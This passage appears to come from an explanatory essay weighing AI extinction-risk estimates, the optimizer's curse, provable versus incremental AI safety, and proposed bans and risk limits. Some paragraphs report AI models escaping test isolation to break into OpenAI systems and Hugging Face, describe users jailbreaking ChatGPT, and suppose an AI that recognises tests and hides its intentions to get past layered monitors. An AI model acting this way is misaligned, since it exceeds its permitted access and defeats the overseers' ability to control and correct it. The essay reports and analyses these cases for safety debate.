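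In a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' estimates also depended on the speed of progress. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. The chance of extinction should be lower, because these estimates include catastrophes that some people survive.

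### The optimizer's curse

There is also a statistical reason to distrust the highest number on a list like Ord's. When people rank uncertain estimates, the top one is likely to be there partly because they overestimated it, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Suppose one threat has a true probability of 0.25% and another has 1%. A researcher who estimates them at 2% and 1.1% will rank them in the wrong order, and the top estimate will be eight times the true value.

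A researcher who ranks many threats using very uncertain estimates could greatly overestimate the top-ranked one. In one set of simulations, a researcher ranks 100 threats, and about two thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. The simulations also assume that threats at least 10 times as dangerous are 10 times as rare. Under these conditions, the researcher overestimates the top-ranked threat by a median factor of more than 50,000.

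That factor applies only to the threat ranked first, which on Ord's list is AI, so it does not correct his figures for nuclear war or pandemics. His asteroid figure is much less exposed because it rests partly on counts of real objects. The factor drops to about 1,000 if the researcher considers only 10 threats. Ord published estimates for about 10, but any others that he or his colleagues considered and dismissed should count too.

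The assumption about the true risks also matters, because it places half of all threats within a factor of two of the smallest one, and hundredfold errors are easily larger than the real differences between them. Nobody can check whether real threats are this close together, because humanity has never gone extinct. If the ranking were mostly noise, separate groups should tend to rank different threats first. The superforecasters, who had fewer ties to effective altruism than the experts, also ranked AI first for extinction. However, they had seen many of the same arguments and could have picked up the same errors.

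The curse is a good reason to treat Ord's 1 in 10 as less reliable than his other figures, but the 50,000 depends too much on its assumptions to be used as a correction. The curse could also explain a preference for asteroid work without zero-risk bias, since a funder may distrust the AI estimate and not care whether any risk reaches zero.

### The break-even point

Eliminating a 1-in-1,000,000 impact risk does more good than cutting AI risk by a tenth, at equal cost, only if AI risk is below 1 in 100,000. Ord's estimate of AI risk would have to be more than 10,000 times too high for that to be true, and the superforecasters' more than 380 times too high. If Ord's estimate were 1,000 times too high, AI risk would be 1 in 10,000, and cutting it by a tenth would still do 10 times as much good as eliminating the impact risk.

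This comparison assumes that the two cuts cost the same, which is its least certain part. If cutting AI risk by a tenth cost 1,000 times as much as eliminating impact risk, it would still prevent more risk per dollar on Ord's estimate, but not on the superforecasters'. The estimates of AI risk in the tournament table differ by a factor of about 26. The cost of reducing that risk by a tenth could be uncertain by much more, because nobody can reliably measure how far a given safety programme lowers the chance of catastrophe. NASA, by contrast, can estimate the cost of a telescope and count the objects it finds. If partial safety measures fail on very capable AI systems, no amount of spending on them would reduce the risk by a tenth.

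## Whether AI must be proved safe or can be made safer by degrees

Some researchers expect partial measures to fail in this way. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argued that a sufficiently capable AI would get past any flawed safeguard, so people should run powerful AI only if it has provable safety. Provable safety means a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated safety requirement, given a model of its surroundings. The alternative is incremental risk reduction, which covers testing, monitoring and other measures that make catastrophe less likely without ruling it out.

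### The argument for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to write software together with a proof that the software obeys rules people have set. A small program would check the proof, and computer chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines would not run software without one. The AI could write the code and the proof but not the checker. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check (one existing checker is 300 lines long), so even a superintelligent AI could not get a false proof accepted. If terrorists asked an AI to design a virus, the design software would block the request, and the machines needed to make and spread the virus would not run.

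They argue that only proof is enough. If a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A powerful enough AI may well find it, and will use it if the AI or its controller is malicious. Evidence of safety can't replace proof, because such an adversary could manipulate the evidence. People who favour other approaches therefore "owe a detailed explanation of how they guarantee success".

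The claim that an unprovable property can be violated rests on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. According to the theorem, any statement that is true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. If no proof exists, the statement must be false in at least one of those situations, but that situation need not be ours. Suppose the axioms describe a data centre's computers but leave out its doors. Nobody could prove from them that an intruder will never walk in, even if every door is locked.

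Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a computer has only a finite number of states. If a set of axioms describes a safe computer completely, one could therefore in principle prove it safe by checking every state it can reach, so a computer for which no such proof exists must have a flaw. But one gigabyte of memory has more than 10^2,000,000,000 possible states, so a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to write down. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that there is a flaw. No set of axioms completely describes laboratories, power grids or people, so a system that includes them could be free of flaws even if no proof of its safety exists.

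Their case doesn't depend on the theorem, though. They accept that a system could be safe without a proof, but their deeper worry is that nobody would know it was safe.

### When the last flaw matters most

The case for proof is strongest when an attacker is good at finding flaws and needs only one. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, each enough to cause a catastrophe, and the attacker finds each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With n flaws left, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.1^n. The table compares this attacker with one who finds each flaw with probability 0.001.

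| Flaws left | Risk from the strong attacker | Risk from the weak attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 1% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Fixing the first 990 flaws lowers the risk from the strong attacker by about a hundred-millionth of a percentage point, and fixing the last one lowers it by 90 points. Paying a large premium for that last repair would be justified. For the weak attacker, the first 990 repairs lower the risk by 62 points and the last lowers it by a tenth of a point.

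Recent AI systems look more like the strong attacker. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had told them to target. Testing also misses flaws that outsiders find quickly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of evaluation.

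In the example, every successful attack is a catastrophe, but neither of these incidents was one. If defenders can notice an intrusion and limit the damage, partial measures are worth more than the table shows.

### What a proof covers

A proof applies to a model of the world, and the model can be wrong or incomplete. Andrew Dickson illustrated this objection in a 2024 critique with Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had a formal guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but it did not cover the physical landing or even a defective transistor in the computer. If software faults make up about 20% of the risk of losing a Mars mission, eliminating them still leaves the other 80%.

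Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, have a less absolute goal, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Their approach has three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which formally states what the system must never do, or may do only with a stated small probability; and a verifier, which checks the system against both. The verifier can produce a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it will.

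Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, replied to Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach does not promise 100% safety and that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model might establish that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Dickson had objected that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would take a simulation of the whole human body. Ammann proposes checking instead whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she concedes that the wider screening system she has in mind is beyond current abilities.

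A proven limit is still only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in a million, this minimum is 99.9% over 1,000 steps but 37% over a million. This is one reason to verify an AI for a short period and then check it again. Ammann also suggests monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a more cautious backup when the data stop matching the model.

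Guaranteed safe AI is therefore a way of reducing risk by degrees. Ammann wants people to use it alongside other methods and thinks it suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots. Even *Provably Safe Systems* lists as an open problem how to prove that the probability of bad outcomes is below a set limit.

A theorem from 2025 seems at first to rule out safe and trusted AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, but they define all three words narrowly:

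- A safe system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- A trusted system is one that people assume to be safe.
- An AGI has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof uses a program that queries the AI about whether the program itself will eventually stop. If the AI answers yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe AI can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the AI can therefore prove that the program stops, although the AI can't give that answer.

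One contrived puzzle is thus enough to disqualify a system as an AGI. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions could still be useful in practice. Their theorem also concerns true and false claims, so it doesn't rule out a proof that a very capable system will never order a dangerous DNA sequence, for example.

### What AI mathematicians have changed

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 plan relied on AI soon becoming very good at finding proofs, and it did. By late 2026, AI systems had solved major open problems in mathematics, often with proofs that a computer could check. The difficulty of finding a proof, once someone has stated precisely what to prove, is no longer a good reason to dismiss the plan.

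Deciding what to prove is still difficult. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer system without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so a system that meets this specification could still let the thief in. A rule such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is far harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that even "harmful advice" has no clear definition, and that if a simpler definition is substituted, an AI pursuing its goals hard may satisfy it in ways nobody intended.

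World models also remain a problem, especially where safety depends on how people behave. Proofs also help only where people require them. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs global standards for powerful hardware, but they report that the weights of one Meta language model leaked within a week after Meta gave researchers access. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model without a proof.

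### Risk limits and bans

Some proposals set a very low limit on risk without requiring proof of safety. In 2025, Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability that humanity will lose control of advanced AI, which he named the "Compton constant" after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him, Compton would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if its chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade, which people accept although it isn't zero.

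A low limit can still lead to the same mistake as zero-risk bias. Suppose an AI system carries a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe but would cut the pandemic risk from 3% to 1%. A limit of three in a million would forbid the system, even though using it would lower total risk by about 1.9 percentage points.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely, which is a lower standard than proof that it is safe.

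US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill also contains more gradual measures. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and the agency would then monitor models and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities.

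An American ban would not remove the risk from AI built elsewhere, so the bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements. According to Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Some AI company employees support it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Someone who believes this has good reason to prefer a ban, even without giving special weight to reducing a risk to zero.

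### The case for reducing risk by degrees

OpenAI wants governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen them as AI improves, so that "perfect does not become the enemy of good". The company has a commercial interest in rules that let it keep building AI, but that doesn't affect whether its argument is sound.

One tool for this approach is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This definition allows some risk. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said developers should have to document safety before continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training. The company said it was still working towards full safety cases, and doubted that they could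 easily be made as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolating models during research, testing and monitoring them when staff use them, and guarding against misuse after release. If three safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous actions and their failures are independent, all three together miss only 0.8%. But an AI that recognises tests and hides its intentions might defeat all three for the same reason, and together they could then miss as much as 20%.

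Bostrom, who proposed maxipok, has given a different reason not to wait for zero risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He calculates that they could expect to live about 1,400 more years if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it at once would therefore raise average life expectancy if the risk x of killing everyone were below about 97%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 would then exceed 40.

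That figure is the break-even point for choosing between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, he usually finds that a high initial risk justifies waiting, though for less than 10 years. Delay is harmful in his models because about 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, and only the number of deaths among people now alive counts, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of superintelligence killing everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

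The result changes if future generations count. A year's delay then takes away only a tiny part of what humanity stands to lose, so a long delay can be worthwhile even for a small cut in risk. Bostrom left that analysis out, and in an online version of the paper he warned that other important factors would also affect the best timing. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom's comparison establishes that giving up superintelligence would not bring total risk to zero, because the dangers it might have reduced would remain.

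### Comparing a guarantee with partial measures

A fair comparison also has to include each option's chance of being adopted. Suppose, for illustration, that AI poses a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. One campaign seeks a guarantee that would eliminate the risk but has a 5% chance of being adopted. Another, at the same cost, seeks partial measures that would cut the risk to 8% and have a 60% chance of being adopted. The first campaign reduces the risk by an expected 0.5 percentage points (5% of 10), and the second by 1.2 (60% of 2).

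These numbers favour the partial measures, but modest changes can reverse the result.

| Assumptions | Expected gain from the guarantee | Expected gain from partial measures |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Guarantee has a 15% chance of adoption | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Partial measures cut the risk only to 9.5% | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| The 10% risk recurs in each of five decades, and partial measures work only in the first | 2.0 points | 0.8 points |
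| The risk recurs in the same way, and both options keep working | 2.0 points | 4.1 points |

In the original comparison, the guarantee is the better option once its chance of adoption exceeds 12%. Ord thinks such chances could rise. He argues in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would let people see the danger in existing systems rather than have to imagine it. Such an agreement might hold without any mathematical proof.

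Partial measures are the worse choice if they barely work, as they would against the strong attacker, or if they stop working as AI improves. A lasting reduction in risk is worth more than a temporary one, but it doesn't have to be complete, as the last row shows.

The two campaigns can also affect each other. If they did not, and the partial measures mattered only when the guarantee failed, pursuing both would produce a total gain of 1.64 points. The gain would be larger if pressure for a ban made governments more willing to accept moderate rules, and smaller if moderate rules led people to think the problem was solved.

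Tegmark and Omohundro's position does not meet the test for zero-risk bias, because they don't accept that partial measures would reduce total risk more with the same resources. They call current work on training AI to follow human preferences valuable, but consider it inadequate against a hostile superintelligence. If they are wrong about that, their mistake is a factual one rather than zero-risk bias. Their demand that every rival approach guarantee success is harder to defend, since it would rule out a method that cut the risk from 10% to 1%. Someone who accepted the original numbers in the comparison and still put all their effort into the guarantee would show the bias.

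Advocates of incremental reduction don't show zero-risk bias either, since they aren't asking for zero risk. They can make the opposite mistake by choosing a safeguard because it is easy to adopt, even when pursuing a less likely international agreement would reduce the risk more on average.
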